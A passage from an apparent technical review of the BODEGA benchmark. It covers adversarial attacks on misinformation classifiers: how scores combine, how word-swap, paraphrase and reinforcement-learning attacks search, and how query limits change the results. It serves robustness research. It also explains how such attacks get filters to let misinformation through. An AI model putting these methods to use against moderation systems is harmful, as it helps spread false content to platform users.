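BODEGA averages the semantic and character scores over successful attacks only, which makes them hard to compare between methods. DeepWordBug succeeded on a third of the articles, and its semantic score of 0.78 covers only those, probably including many that were already close to the decision threshold. BERT-ATTACK's 0.63 also covers harder articles, which may have needed more changes. Comparing how well the two methods preserve meaning would require using only the articles on which both succeeded.

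The published semantic and character scores only make sense as averages over successful attacks, although Przybyła and colleagues describe the component scores as averages "over the dataset" in their overview of the shared task. Against the BiLSTM on rumours, for example, SINAI has a confusion score of 0.17, a semantic score of 0.85 and a character score of 1.00. Their product matches the reported BODEGA score of 0.14. If failures counted as 0, the average semantic score could not be higher than 0.17.

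Multiplying the three averages gives only an approximation of the BODEGA score, because BODEGA multiplies the scores for each text before averaging. For one experiment, the exact relationship is

Average BODEGA = confusion × (semantic × character + covariance)

Confusion is the success rate, and semantic and character are the average similarity scores over successful attacks. The covariance measures whether the two similarity scores rise and fall together. Suppose an attack succeeds on two texts, scoring 0.9 for both meaning and characters on the first and 0.5 for both on the second. The average of the products is (0.81 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.53 and the product of the averages is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the covariance is 0.53 − 0.49 = 0.04.

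The difference is usually small for attacks that replace a few words, since their character scores vary little, but it is larger for SCPN. In Przybyła and colleagues' full results, SCPN's targeted attack on the BiLSTM for propaganda has average success, meaning and character scores of 0.98, 0.37 and 0.48. These multiply to 0.17, but the reported BODEGA score is 0.20, so paraphrases that kept more of the wording must also have kept more of the meaning.

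The average BODEGA score can also differ from the product of the three average component scores because each is averaged over victims separately. For BERT-ATTACK, the three averages in the table multiply to 0.55, while the reported 0.56 is the mean of its BODEGA scores against the four victims, which range from 0.45 to 0.64.

### Whether equal weighting is fair

The formula gives the three scores equal weight, because a 10% fall in any of them lowers the product by 10%. But scores that vary more between attack methods have much more influence on the ranking. Excluding SCPN, the methods' average character scores on news range from 0.96 to 1.00, their semantic scores from 0.46 to 0.78, and their confusion scores from 0.33 to 0.90. The character score therefore has almost no effect on how these methods rank.

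Raising the semantic score to a higher power gives meaning more weight, which is one way to test how much a ranking depends on the exact weighting. Using the averages in the table, BERT-ATTACK would stay ahead of DeepWordBug on news up to the fourth power and fall behind at the fifth.

Rankings with smaller gaps are less secure. On propaganda, the genetic algorithm has the highest BODEGA score, at 0.49, followed by BERT-ATTACK at 0.46. It succeeds more often (84% against 72%) but preserves slightly less meaning (a semantic score of 0.65 against 0.69). Squaring the semantic score would narrow the gap to about 0.32 against 0.31. Someone who cares more about meaning than success could reasonably consider the two methods equally good.

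### The penalty on good paraphrases

The character score makes sense when an attacker wants to hide changes from someone who has seen the original text. But readers of misinformation usually haven't seen it, and someone who wants to spread a false story may not care whether it keeps its original wording.

Suppose a paraphrase keeps exactly the same message and gets a semantic score of 0.90 and a character score of 0.40. If it changes the victim's decision, its BODEGA score is 0.36. A clumsy word replacement that also changes the decision, with a semantic score of 0.60 and a character score of 0.97, would get 0.58 even though it distorts the message more. Reordering paragraphs also lowers the BODEGA score. The semantic score stays high because BODEGA can still pair each sentence with its counterpart, but the character score falls because Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving text.

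The character penalty makes BODEGA a poor test of language models that rewrite whole sentences. A low score could mean that the model failed to preserve the meaning, or only that it used different words. Researchers can distinguish the two by reporting the semantic score separately, or by also calculating the product without the character score.

### Small edits that change the meaning

The opposite problem arises when a tiny edit changes a text's meaning. In their discussion of the shared task, Przybyła and colleagues give the example of changing 1990 to 1991. The average fact-checking text has 41 words, or about 250 characters, so changing one digit gives a character score above 0.99.

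BLEURT may penalise the change in meaning, but averaging weakens the penalty. Suppose the semantic score is 0.70 for the altered claim and 1.00 for the unchanged evidence. The average is 0.85, and so is the BODEGA score. BERT-ATTACK's successful examples on this task average only about 0.68 for meaning and characters combined. An edit that may have made a true claim false would therefore score better than a typical successful attack.

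This seems to have happened in the shared task. OpenFact, the team of Lewoniewski and colleagues, scored 0.80 on fact checking against all three victims. The organisers found that some key information in its texts, such as times and places, had changed, and human annotators judged that most of the examples they checked no longer had the same meaning.

Negation is similar. Deleting "not" and the space after it takes four edits. If BLEURT gives the affected sentence a score of 0.30, a single 24-word sentence would have a BODEGA score of about 0.29. In an article with 30 sentences, the other 29 would raise both the average BLEURT score and the BODEGA score to about 0.98.

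How serious this is depends on the task, but BODEGA averages over sentences in the same way for hyperpartisan articles and rumour threads. A hyperpartisan article usually remains hyperpartisan after an attack reverses the meaning of one sentence, so a small penalty may be appropriate. In a rumour thread, the initial post determines the label, and reversing its meaning can turn a rumour into a denial.

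### An unexplained gap in the semantic scores

A large discrepancy in the shared task results affects how much the newer attacks appear to have improved. In attacks on the BiLSTM news classifier, BERT-ATTACK and OpenFact both have a character score of 0.99, meaning they change about 1% of the characters. But BERT-ATTACK appears to lose a third of the meaning, with a semantic score of 0.66, while OpenFact scores 0.93.

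Better synonyms could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. An average article has 709 words, or roughly 4,300 characters, so 1% is about 43 edits. If replacing a word takes six edits, as in the "Despite" example, 43 edits would replace about seven words. If those words were in seven different sentences out of 30, and each replacement halved its sentence's semantic score, the average would still be about 0.88. For the average to fall to 0.66, sentences that BERT-ATTACK didn't deliberately change would probably have to score lower too.

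The gap appeared again when Lewoniewski and colleagues ran BERT-ATTACK themselves on the same task and victim. They got a semantic score of 0.64 and a character score of 0.99. Their own word-replacement method got a semantic score of 0.92 with the same character score.

The table compares BERT-ATTACK with the two highest-scoring teams, OpenFact and TextTrojaners, in attacks on the BiLSTM for the other tasks. Each cell shows the semantic score followed by the character score.

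| Task | How BODEGA divides the text | BERT-ATTACK | OpenFact | TextTrojaners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Not divided | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.77 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
| Fact checking | Claim and evidence | 0.73 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.94 |
| News | Sentences | 0.66 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.99 |
| Rumours | Sentences | 0.41 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.96 |

In longer texts, a few replacements should leave most sentences intact, so the semantic score should rise. It does for both teams' attacks, but BERT-ATTACK's score falls, and the gap is widest on the two tasks where BODEGA splits the text into sentences.

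Changes to capital letters and spacing are one possible cause. Many attack methods split a text into tokens and don't restore the original capitals and spacing. Przybyła and colleagues say that BODEGA's scoring ignores these differences. If this correction worked for the character score but not fully for the semantic score, BLEURT would receive text with altered formatting in every sentence. However, the same formatting should also lower BERT-ATTACK's score on single propaganda sentences, where the gap is small.

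Another possibility is that unusual spacing or missing line breaks cause LAMBO to split the modified text in different places from the original. BLEURT would then compare whole sentences with fragments, or with two sentences joined together. This fits the pattern in the table better, since it would affect only tasks whose texts have several sentences. But OpenFact used different attack methods for different tasks, so the tasks can't be compared directly.

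Differences between software libraries may also matter. BODEGA runs BERT-ATTACK through OpenAttack, while some of OpenFact's methods come from TextAttack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) note that public libraries often contain rewritten versions of attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and that this can cause bugs or an unnoticed loss of performance. This makes an implementation problem plausible here but doesn't show that one occurred.

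Neither the organisers nor Lewoniewski and colleagues explain the gap, which could considerably change how the results are interpreted. If BERT-ATTACK had OpenFact's semantic score of 0.93, its BODEGA score on this task would be about 0.90 instead of 0.64, slightly above the 0.89 of OpenFact, the newer attack.

To narrow down the cause, researchers could pass each article through BERT-ATTACK's tokenisation without replacing any words, then score the result against the original. A semantic score well below 1 would show that formatting or sentence splitting is responsible. Until someone runs this test, comparisons between BERT-ATTACK and attacks from other libraries are unreliable on long texts.

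### Accuracy and similarity thresholds

The usual alternative to BODEGA's score is the victim classifier's accuracy after an attack constrained by a similarity threshold. Accuracy shows a developer directly how much worse the classifier becomes, but it differs from the confusion score. If a classifier is 80% accurate and an untargeted attack changes every decision, the confusion score is 1.00, but accuracy falls only to 20%, because the attack also corrects the 20% of decisions that were wrong.

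One advantage of a similarity threshold over BODEGA is that the result is easier to interpret. With a threshold, a score of 40% means that the attack found an acceptable example for 40% of the texts. A BODEGA score of 0.40 could mean perfect examples for 40% of the texts or mediocre ones for all of them.

Researchers can record the similarity of every successful example and report the success rate at several similarity thresholds, such as 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Readers could then see whether one attack is better at every threshold or only at some.

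BODEGA hasn't completely removed thresholds, because the attack methods may have their own limits, and Przybyła and colleagues ran almost all of them with default settings. A method with strict defaults may reject a candidate that would have changed the victim's decision. BODEGA then records a failure, which can make a good search procedure look weak.

### Other measures of meaning

BERTScore also uses a language model to compare texts, but it works with individual tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. For every token in one text, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the other. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is

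cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

BERTScore averages the best-match scores of the original's tokens to get recall and those of the modified text's tokens to get precision. It then combines the two in the same way as the F-score.

BERTScore works well for synonyms but can underestimate the effect of a negation. If an attack deletes "not" from a 12-word sentence, the other 11 words still have nearly perfect matches. Even if the best match for "not" scored only 0.5, recall would be about 0.96. Przybyła and colleagues preferred BLEURT because it agrees better with human judgements than BERTScore does.

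Sentence embeddings represent a whole sentence or passage as one vector and compare two texts with the same cosine formula. They are quick to calculate and don't require matching tokens, so a good paraphrase can score highly. However, they tend to capture the topic of a text better than its exact claims. "The suspects were killed" and "The suspects were not killed" are about the same event and may have very similar vectors. Embeddings would reduce BODEGA's penalty on paraphrases but could worsen its problem with small factual changes.

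None of these measures directly tests whether the original label still applies. A researcher could use a large language model to check this, with a different question for each task. For fact checking, the question could be whether the evidence still refutes the modified claim. For propaganda, it could be whether the sentence still contains a manipulative technique. This check would allow extensive rewording but reject an edit that changed a crucial date.

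BODEGA doesn't measure whether a text looks tampered with, but researchers can prompt a language model to assess this. Dyrmishi surveyed 378 people and concluded that existing text attacks are impractical where humans are involved, because people notice the changes.

A language model judge can make the same mistakes as the victim classifier. If a misspelling confuses one transformer, it may confuse another, particularly when both have the same tokeniser. The judge may also give higher scores to texts written by a similar model, which would be a problem when the attack also uses a language model. Its answers can change with the prompt's wording and the model version, so researchers would have to keep both fixed for every attack. They would also have to compare a sample of the answers with human judgements on each task.

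## Choosing attack methods and a query limit

The result of a robustness test depends on which attacks researchers run and how many queries they allow. BODEGA includes eight attack methods and doesn't limit queries. Among these, BERT-ATTACK has the highest average score on three of the four tasks, but it fails on every news article when limited to 50 queries per text.

### How the attacks search

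Most of the methods follow a similar pattern. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, use the invented claim "Drinking orange juice causes DEATH!" as an example. Suppose a victim gives this claim a score of 0.90 for being non-credible. With made-up numbers, a typical attack would

1. delete or mask each word in turn and query the victim, finding that the score falls to 0.60 without "causes" but only to 0.88 without "juice",
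2. propose replacements for "causes", the more influential word, such as "provokes" and "brings", and
3. query the victim with each replacement and keep the one that lowers the score most.

If the score is still above 0.5, the attack keeps that replacement and moves on to the next most influential word. This is a greedy search because it makes the change that helps most at each step.

The first step, ranking the words, takes about one query per word, so an article needs many more queries than a sentence. DeepWordBug makes few further attempts after the ranking and averages 27 queries on propaganda sentences, which have a mean length of 24 words.

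A greedy search can get stuck because it develops only one version of the text. It may miss two replacements that work well together if neither lowers the score much by itself. Population-based methods keep a group of versions. The genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues can combine replacements that arose in separate versions. In SememePSO, which uses particle swarm optimisation, each particle is a modified text whose velocity is its probability of changing further. The particles move towards texts with better scores.

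Przybyła and colleagues used eight attack methods, all from the OpenAttack library. They left out methods that need white-box access and those that did badly in preliminary tests.

| Method | What it changes | Source of replacements | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | Substituting, deleting, inserting or reordering characters | Greedy |
| PWWS | Words | Synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database | Greedy |
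| TextFooler | Words | Near-synonyms with the same part of speech | Greedy |
| BERT-ATTACK | Words | BERT's predictions for that position | Greedy |
| BAE | Words, including new ones it inserts | BERT's predictions for that position | Greedy |
| Genetic | Words | Words with similar GloVe vectors | Population-based |
| SememePSO | Words | Words that share sememes, or basic units of meaning | Population-based |
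| SCPN | Whole sentences | A model trained to paraphrase | Blind |

GloVe and WordNet give the same replacements for a word wherever it appears. BERT's replacements depend on the surrounding sentence, so they can differ for "bank" in an article about rivers and one about finance. But a word that fits the sentence isn't necessarily a synonym. For example, BERT may assign "north" and "south" equal probability in the same position.

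SCPN searches blindly, generating paraphrases without using the victim's scores and then submitting them to see whether any changes the decision. Its paraphrasing model was trained on sentences produced by machine translation between English and Czech.

Przybyła and colleagues switched off a feature of BERT-ATTACK that tries combinations of word fragments, because it was too slow for long documents. BERT-ATTACK might therefore do somewhat better with this feature on.

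### Results without a query limit

The table shows Przybyła and colleagues' results for untargeted attacks, averaged over the four victim classifiers. Each cell gives the BODEGA score, the success rate and the average number of queries per text.

| Method | News | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.56 / 90% / 910 | 0.46 / 72% / 76 | 0.57 / 83% / 153 | 0.25 / 62% / 860 |
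| Genetic | 0.38 / 81% / 1,741 | 0.49 / 84% / 887 | 0.52 / 77% / 846 | 0.24 / 53% / 2,605 |
| PWWS | 0.37 / 79% / 2,052 | 0.46 / 74% / 132 | 0.48 / 69% / 226 | 0.21 / 46% / 1,107 |
| TextFooler | 0.34 / 77% / 793 | 0.41 / 72% / 62 | 0.46 / 70% / 110 | 0.18 / 46% / 654 |
| SememePSO | 0.19 / 40% / 309 | 0.41 / 68% / 100 | 0.44 / 65% / 145 | 0.12 / 26% / 330 |
| BAE | 0.36 / 60% / 589 | 0.14 / 21% / 33 | 0.35 / 53% / 79 | 0.10 / 24% / 311 |
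| DeepWordBug | 0.25 / 33% / 391 | 0.20 / 26% / 27 | 0.26 / 31% / 54 | 0.13 / 19% / 236 |
| SCPN | 0.00 / 82% / 12 | 0.11 / 54% / 12 | 0.07 / 66% / 12 | 0.01 / 41% / 11 |

BERT-ATTACK leads clearly on news and by a smaller margin on fact checking. On rumours, it leads the genetic algorithm by only 0.01, which is too small to mean much. On propaganda, the genetic algorithm has a small lead but uses nearly 12 times as many queries as BERT-ATTACK.

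In Przybyła and colleagues' tests, the genetic algorithm comes second on both long-text tasks, so it finds usable examples in long texts. It is impractical there because it needs more than 1,700 queries for an average article and 2,600 for a rumour thread. The scores therefore only partly support the paper's conclusion that very extensive searches such as this one find good examples only in short texts and become unfeasible for longer ones.

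They also attribute BERT-ATTACK's success to its use of context, which they say makes replacements more appropriate and raises the semantic score. This fits the news results, where BERT-ATTACK's semantic score is 0.63, compared with 0.48 for both PWWS and the genetic algorithm. On fact checking, though, the three methods' semantic scores are within 0.02 of one another, and on rumours BERT-ATTACK scores lowest. Its advantage on those two tasks comes from changing more of the classifiers' decisions.

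The comparison with BAE also shows that using BERT doesn't guarantee a high success rate. BAE gets its replacements from the same kind of model and can also insert words, but it succeeds on only 21% of propaganda sentences, compared with 72% for BERT-ATTACK. Przybyła and colleagues attribute the difference to small implementation details. BAE also makes fewer than half as many queries on this task, so it may stop searching earlier.

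Low query counts can be misleading for the same reason. BODEGA averages queries over all attacked texts, including failures, so a method that stops early can have a low average even if it rarely succeeds. Dividing the average number of queries by the success rate gives a rough estimate of queries per successful example. On propaganda, DeepWordBug and BERT-ATTACK both need about 105 queries per success, although DeepWordBug makes only 27 queries per text. TextFooler needs about 86. On news, DeepWordBug needs nearly 1,200 queries per success, compared with about 1,000 for BERT-ATTACK.

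DeepWordBug does better in some targeted attacks. Against BERT on propaganda, it ties with BERT-ATTACK at 0.50 and uses 36 queries per text instead of 100. It also scores highest of all the methods in targeted attacks on the BiLSTM and BERT rumour classifiers. A researcher who discarded it because of its untargeted averages would miss these weaknesses in the classifiers.

### TREPAT and the 50-query limit

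Przybyła and colleagues left queries unlimited in BODEGA because services differ in how many submissions they accept. They later developed an attack called TREPAT, presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, and tested it with a limit of 50 queries per text to simulate an attacker whom a platform would block after too many attempts.

TREPAT uses a language model to propose changes. The idea is that a model asked to reword a sentence can suggest several plausible changes at once, including changes to phrases that word-by-word methods can't make. The attack has four steps:

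1. It divides the text into fragments, usually sentences or long phrases, because small language models often omit information when they reword longer passages.
2. A language model produces several rewordings of each fragment.
3. An algorithm compares each rewording with the original fragment and separates it into individual edits.
4. A beam search applies these edits in different combinations and queries the victim with the results.

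In one example, the language model rewords the sentence "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" by changing "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused" and "discontent" to "unease". A full rewording like this often alters far more than is needed to change the victim's decision. If the first edit alone is enough, TREPAT can leave the rest of the sentence as it was.

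Beam search is a compromise between a greedy search and trying every combination. After each round of queries, TREPAT keeps the five versions that lowered the victim's confidence most and adds more edits to them. If it runs out of edits, the language model rewords the best version so far. TREPAT also discards edits that only add or only delete words, because these often come from a phrase that the model has moved, and applying only half of the move would damage the meaning.

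Przybyła and colleagues also tested a simple version of TREPAT that submits the language model's rewordings without splitting them into edits. For comparison, they ran the usual BERT-ATTACK and a version that picks words in random order. Because the random-order version uses no queries to rank words, it can try a replacement with its first query.

The table gives the BODEGA score and success rate of each attack against BERT. The first results column comes from the original BODEGA experiments, which had no query limit, and the other columns use a limit of 50 queries.

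| Task | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK | BERT-ATTACK, random order | TREPAT, simple | TREPAT, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.43 / 70% | 0.23 / 35% | 0.23 / 35% | 0.16 / 56% | 0.23 / 39% |
| Fact checking | 0.53 / 77% | 0.23 / 31% | 0.12 / 17% | 0.38 / 64% | 0.33 / 44% |
| Rumours | 0.18 / 44% | 0.03 / 5% | 0.03 / 6% | 0.10 / 17% | 0.12 / 14% |
| News | 0.60 / 96% | 0.00 / 0% | 0.07 / 11% | 0.26 / 30% | 0.17 / 19% |

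On news, a limit of 50 queries reduces BERT-ATTACK's success rate from almost 100% to zero. It used all 50 queries on every article, as expected if it was still ranking words when it reached the limit. Choosing words at random instead raises its success rate to 11%. On fact checking, however, random order almost halves the success rate. With 41 words to rank, BERT-ATTACK can usually finish ranking with a few queries left, and knowing which words matter is worth the queries used to rank them.

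The simple version of TREPAT does best on news and fact checking, and the full version does best on rumours. Whole rewordings change more classifier decisions than separate edits but preserve less of the original text. On propaganda, the simple version succeeds more often than any other attack, but its semantic score is only 0.54 and its character score is 0.46.

Full TREPAT and BERT-ATTACK tie on propaganda because TREPAT's lower character score offsets its slightly higher success rate. TREPAT's character score is 0.82, compared with 0.92 for BERT-ATTACK, because it replaces longer phrases. The two preserve about the same amount of meaning, with semantic scores of 0.71 for TREPAT and 0.72 for BERT-ATTACK. Multiplying only the average success rates and semantic scores would put TREPAT ahead, at about 0.28 compared with 0.25.

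Przybyła and colleagues argue in the BODEGA paper that local changes work better than rewording whole sentences because they offer more candidates to try. These results also qualify that explanation, since Simple TREPAT rewords whole fragments and still beats BERT-ATTACK on three tasks when queries are limited. SCPN's poor scores may be due more to its 2018 paraphrasing model than to paraphrasing in general.

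The doubt about BERT-ATTACK's semantic scores on long texts applies here too. In successful attacks on news, the random-order version changes only about 0.6% of the characters but has a semantic score of 0.67, while full TREPAT changes slightly more and scores 0.94. If the random-order version had full TREPAT's semantic score, it would rise from 0.07 to about 0.10 on news, still well below full TREPAT.

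### Limits from 10 to 250 queries

A single limit could favour an attack designed for it, so Przybyła and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries per text. They averaged the BODEGA scores over all four tasks and victims. Both versions of TREPAT clearly beat the other methods at 10, 50 and 100 queries, but BeamAttack had the advantage at 250. BeamAttack came from the InCrediblAE shared task, and its developers designed it without a query limit in mind.

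At 50 queries, the average score is 0.24 for simple TREPAT, 0.23 for full TREPAT, 0.15 for random-order BERT-ATTACK, 0.14 for ordinary BERT-ATTACK and 0.08 for BeamAttack. BeamAttack is the weakest method at this limit, although it is the strongest at 250 queries. Without a limit, BERT-ATTACK averages 0.46 over the same tasks and victims, so the 50-query limit lowers its score by about 70%.

TREPAT had some advantages in this comparison. Przybyła and colleagues chose its language model and prompts in preliminary experiments with the same 50-query limit and the same victims, though with different texts. They adapted BERT-ATTACK in only one respect and ran BeamAttack with the smallest settings its developers had considered. They acknowledge that BeamAttack and other methods could probably do better with more tuning.

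The choice of language model made little difference. Of the six models they tried, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters, the smallest scored highest on news and rumours. They chose OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, because its developers had been unusually open about how they built it. Prompts that asked for a change of style worked best. An informal style scored highest for news, propaganda and fact checking, whose texts come from journalism or an encyclopaedia, and a formal style scored highest for rumour threads. The victim classifiers may have learned to associate each category with a certain style, so moving away from that style lowers their confidence.

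The limit counts only queries to the victim, so TREPAT can generate any number of rewordings with its own language model. This is a fair way to simulate a platform's restrictions, but two attacks with the same number of queries may require very different amounts of computation.

### XARELLO and experience with the same victim

The attacks described so far treat each text separately. Even if replacing a certain adjective has fooled the victim a hundred times, the attack has to search for that weakness again in the next text. Misinformation campaigns can run for years, and the people behind them may learn what a platform's filter misses. Przybyła and colleagues designed XARELLO to simulate an attacker with this kind of experience.

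XARELLO uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each one and adjusts itself to earn higher rewards. Here an action replaces one token with one of 20 candidates from BERT. The reward is 1 if the replacement produces an adversarial example. Otherwise, for ordinary words, it is

Reward = (new score − previous score) × (1 − 2 × original decision)

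The scores are the victim's confidence that the text is non-credible, and the original decision is 1 for non-credible and 0 for credible. The second factor only sets the sign. It is −1 if the victim originally classified the text as non-credible, so lowering the score from 0.90 to 0.75 gives a reward of 0.15. It is 1 if the victim originally classified the text as credible, so raising the score gives a positive reward.

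In the adaptation phase, XARELLO trains a neural network on texts outside the attack set to predict the reward from each possible replacement, including rewards from later steps. In the attack phase, the network stops learning. XARELLO makes the replacement with the highest predicted reward, queries the victim and continues from there. It can make up to 200 queries on a short text and up to 1,000 on an article or thread.

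The table compares BERT-ATTACK with XARELLO, before and after XARELLO's adaptation, in untargeted attacks on BERT. The cells show the BODEGA score, success rate and average number of queries.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | XARELLO before adaptation | XARELLO after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.43 / 70% / 80 | 0.36 / 77% / 90 | 0.51 / 96% / 30 |
| Fact checking | 0.53 / 77% / 147 | 0.56 / 86% / 74 | 0.77 / 99% / 7 |
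| Rumours | 0.18 / 44% / 774 | 0.15 / 33% / 764 | 0.23 / 44% / 632 |
| News | 0.60 / 96% / 648 | 0.34 / 56% / 600 | 0.34 / 58% / 564 |

Comparing XARELLO with and without adaptation separates the effect of experience from that of the search procedure. On fact checking, experience raises the score from 0.56 to 0.77 and reduces the queries from 74 to 7. On news it makes almost no difference. An article can fill the 512-token input, which gives XARELLO more than 10,000 possible replacements at each step. During adaptation it can make only five replacements before starting again. These rarely change the classifier's decision on an article, so XARELLO seldom receives the full reward.

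Averaged over the four tasks, adapted XARELLO scores 0.68 against the BiLSTM, 0.46 against BERT and 0.58 against Gemma 2B, compared with 0.51, 0.44 and 0.47 for BERT-ATTACK. XARELLO's higher scores don't necessarily mean its texts are more convincing. In a review of 67 successful propaganda examples, Przybyła and colleagues found that it relied heavily on replacing parts of words, which produced non-words such as "hypoclipically". Some readers might miss these non-words, but other replacements made the sentence ungrammatical.

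The query counts also leave out adaptation. For propaganda, XARELLO trained on 2,920 sentences 20 times, making five attempts at each sentence per pass and one to five queries per attempt. That comes to between 292,000 and 1.46 million queries. At 100 posts a day, even the lower figure would take one account eight years. *Know Thine Enemy* argues that a platform is more likely to allow 5 similar messages in a row than 133, but XARELLO sends those 5 only after the much larger number of queries used for adaptation.

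An organisation that posts on a huge scale could spread the training queries over many texts, provided the platform doesn't update its classifier in the meantime. But *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), a paper on attacks by language models against misinformation detectors, rejects reinforcement learning for this purpose because every training step needs a query and commercial services limit and charge for queries. XARELLO is therefore most useful as a test of what an exceptionally experienced attacker could do. Its query count isn't comparable with that of an attack that starts with no knowledge of the victim.

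### How realistic the attacker's access is

A limit of 50 queries makes a test more realistic in one respect, but platforms also rarely reveal confidence scores. When a filter rejects a post, the user normally learns only that it was rejected. All the attacks in this section except SCPN use the scores to guide their search, so they would have much less information if they received only the filter's decisions.

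Przybyła and colleagues kept the classifier's scores available to the attacks in their TREPAT experiments, partly for ethical reasons. A company that runs a filter can see its own classifier's scores and use the attack to test it, while an outsider can't apply the attack directly. The measured success rates therefore probably overestimate what an outsider could achieve with the same methods and number of queries. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act may require platforms to disclose more about their moderation in future.

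The figure of 10 to 100 posts a day is also uncertain. Platforms don't publish their limits, and Przybyła and colleagues took the estimate from the help pages of companies whose software schedules social media posts. It covers all of a user's posts, and a platform might notice 50 versions of the same post much sooner. On the other hand, one organisation may control many accounts.

Some attackers may have no effective query limit. If a platform uses a publicly available filter, an attacker can run a private copy. BODEGA's grey-box access also includes the training data, which an attacker could use to train a substitute classifier and query it freely. How well this would work depends on whether adversarial examples for the substitute also fool the original. In the BODEGA paper, Przybyła and colleagues expect attacks on a fine-tuned BERT to reveal weaknesses in other classifiers that use BERT,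 but in *Know Thine Enemy* they write that adversarial examples work only against the model attacked to find them. Neither paper tests this.

### Which attacks and limit to use

A useful set of attacks should vary in the unit of text they change and the way they search. DeepWordBug changes characters, BERT-ATTACK replaces words, and TREPAT rewords whole phrases and sentences. The genetic algorithm is worth including for short texts, where its broader search finds examples that greedy methods miss. SCPN adds little because its output barely resembles the original. Researchers who include XARELLO should report its results separately, along with the number of queries it used for adaptation.

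The query limit should reflect who might attack the classifier. For a social media filter, 50 queries per text is a reasonable starting point, though the evidence for that exact number is weak. For a classifier that anyone can download, a test without a limit makes more sense. Reporting results at several limits is better still, because the ranking of attacks can reverse between 50 and 250 queries.

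If the software records the number of queries at which each attack succeeds, researchers need to run the attack only once, with a high limit, to calculate the success rate at every lower limit. The average query count isn't enough to calculate these rates. For example, BERT-ATTACK averages 80 queries per propaganda sentence against BERT, but it succeeds on 35% of the sentences within 50 queries.

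Researchers must use the same attacks and query limit for every victim. They often summarise a victim's vulnerability with its best-attack score, the highest BODEGA score that any tested attack reaches against it on a given task. Adding an attack can raise this score but never lower it, so a victim tested against eight attacks will tend to seem more vulnerable than one tested against three.

Even using the same attack on every classifier can give a misleading comparison if the attack suits one of them better. On fact checking without a query limit, DeepWordBug changes 53% of BERT's decisions but only 9% of Gemma 2B's, which makes Gemma look far more robust. BERT-ATTACK changes 77% of BERT's decisions and 83% of Gemma 2B's. Someone who tested BERT with one attack and Gemma with the other could find either model more robust, depending on which attack each received.

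Comparing scores obtained under different query limits can be just as misleading. With no limit, BERT-ATTACK scores 0.53 against BERT and 0.58 against Gemma 7B on fact checking. With a limit of 50 queries for BERT only, its score falls to 0.23, which makes Gemma look more than twice as vulnerable.

An attack that learns, such as XARELLO, must be trained separately for each victim classifier, because each trained network learns the weaknesses of one particular victim. To keep the comparison fair, researchers should give the attack the same practice texts and the same number of adaptation queries for each victim, then apply the same query limit in the attack phase.

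## Comparing results across tasks

Przybyła and colleagues report that in untargeted attacks, the highest BODEGA scores averaged over the four victims are 0.57 for fact checking, 0.56 for hyperpartisan news, 0.49 for propaganda and 0.25 for rumours. With about 400 texts per task, the 0.01 gap between fact checking and hyperpartisan news is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between rumours and the other tasks is large. Most of that gap disappears in targeted attacks, where the attacker only tries to make rumours pass as credible.

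### What makes a text easy or hard to attack

A hyperpartisan article is usually slanted throughout, so there are many places where an attack can change a word without altering the overall message. For example, BERT-ATTACK fooled the BiLSTM by changing "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" in an article celebrating the Syrian government's recapture of the city. The change introduces a factual error but leaves the article just as partisan.

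A single sentence has fewer places for a harmless edit than a news article, and each edit changes a larger share of the text. Turning "Despite" into "Given" takes six character edits, which is about 5% of the propaganda sentence discussed earlier but would be about 0.1% of an average news article.

Fact-checking texts are also short, and almost every word of a claim can affect whether it is true. In their overview of the shared task, Przybyła and colleagues conclude that it is hard to change anything in these texts without drastically affecting the meaning. Fact checking still has the highest scores. A likely reason is that BODEGA also counts an edit as a success when the edit changes the correct answer. BERT and both Gemma models classify unmodified claims almost perfectly, so part of the 0.57 may come from victims that classified the altered claim correctly.

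For rumours, Przybyła and colleagues suggest that every post in a thread hints at the thread's credibility, so an attacker has to make many changes. They add that tweets are very different from the well-formed text on which models such as BERT learned to predict words. They attribute the low BODEGA score mostly to a low success rate, but the semantic score contributes at least as much. BERT-ATTACK's success rate is about a quarter lower on rumours than on fact checking (62% compared with 83%), while its semantic score is more than two fifths lower (0.42 compared with 0.72). The unexplained drop in BERT-ATTACK's semantic scores on texts with many sentences may account for some of this gap.

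Results from the shared task also suggest that rumour threads are not inherently hard to attack. OpenFact's attack on the BiLSTM scored 0.84 for rumours, higher than its 0.80 for fact checking and 0.65 for propaganda. Against BERT, however, Lewoniewski and colleagues again found rumours the hardest task, with a score of 0.65 compared with 0.91 for news.

Text length does not explain the order of the tasks. News articles and rumour threads are both long, but they are at opposite ends of the untargeted ranking if we ignore fact checking's negligible lead over news. Length is a better guide to the number of queries, because BERT-ATTACK needs several times as many for articles and threads as for the shorter texts. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) gives mean lengths of 314 words for news and 146 for rumours, less than half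 the means given earlier, but in both sets of figures the average article is a little over twice as long as the average thread.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The table shows the best-attack score for each task and victim, with the untargeted score first and the targeted score second. The last row averages these scores, so the untargeted average for rumours is 0.26 instead of the 0.25 that BERT-ATTACK achieves alone.

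| Victim | News | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.20 / 0.39 |
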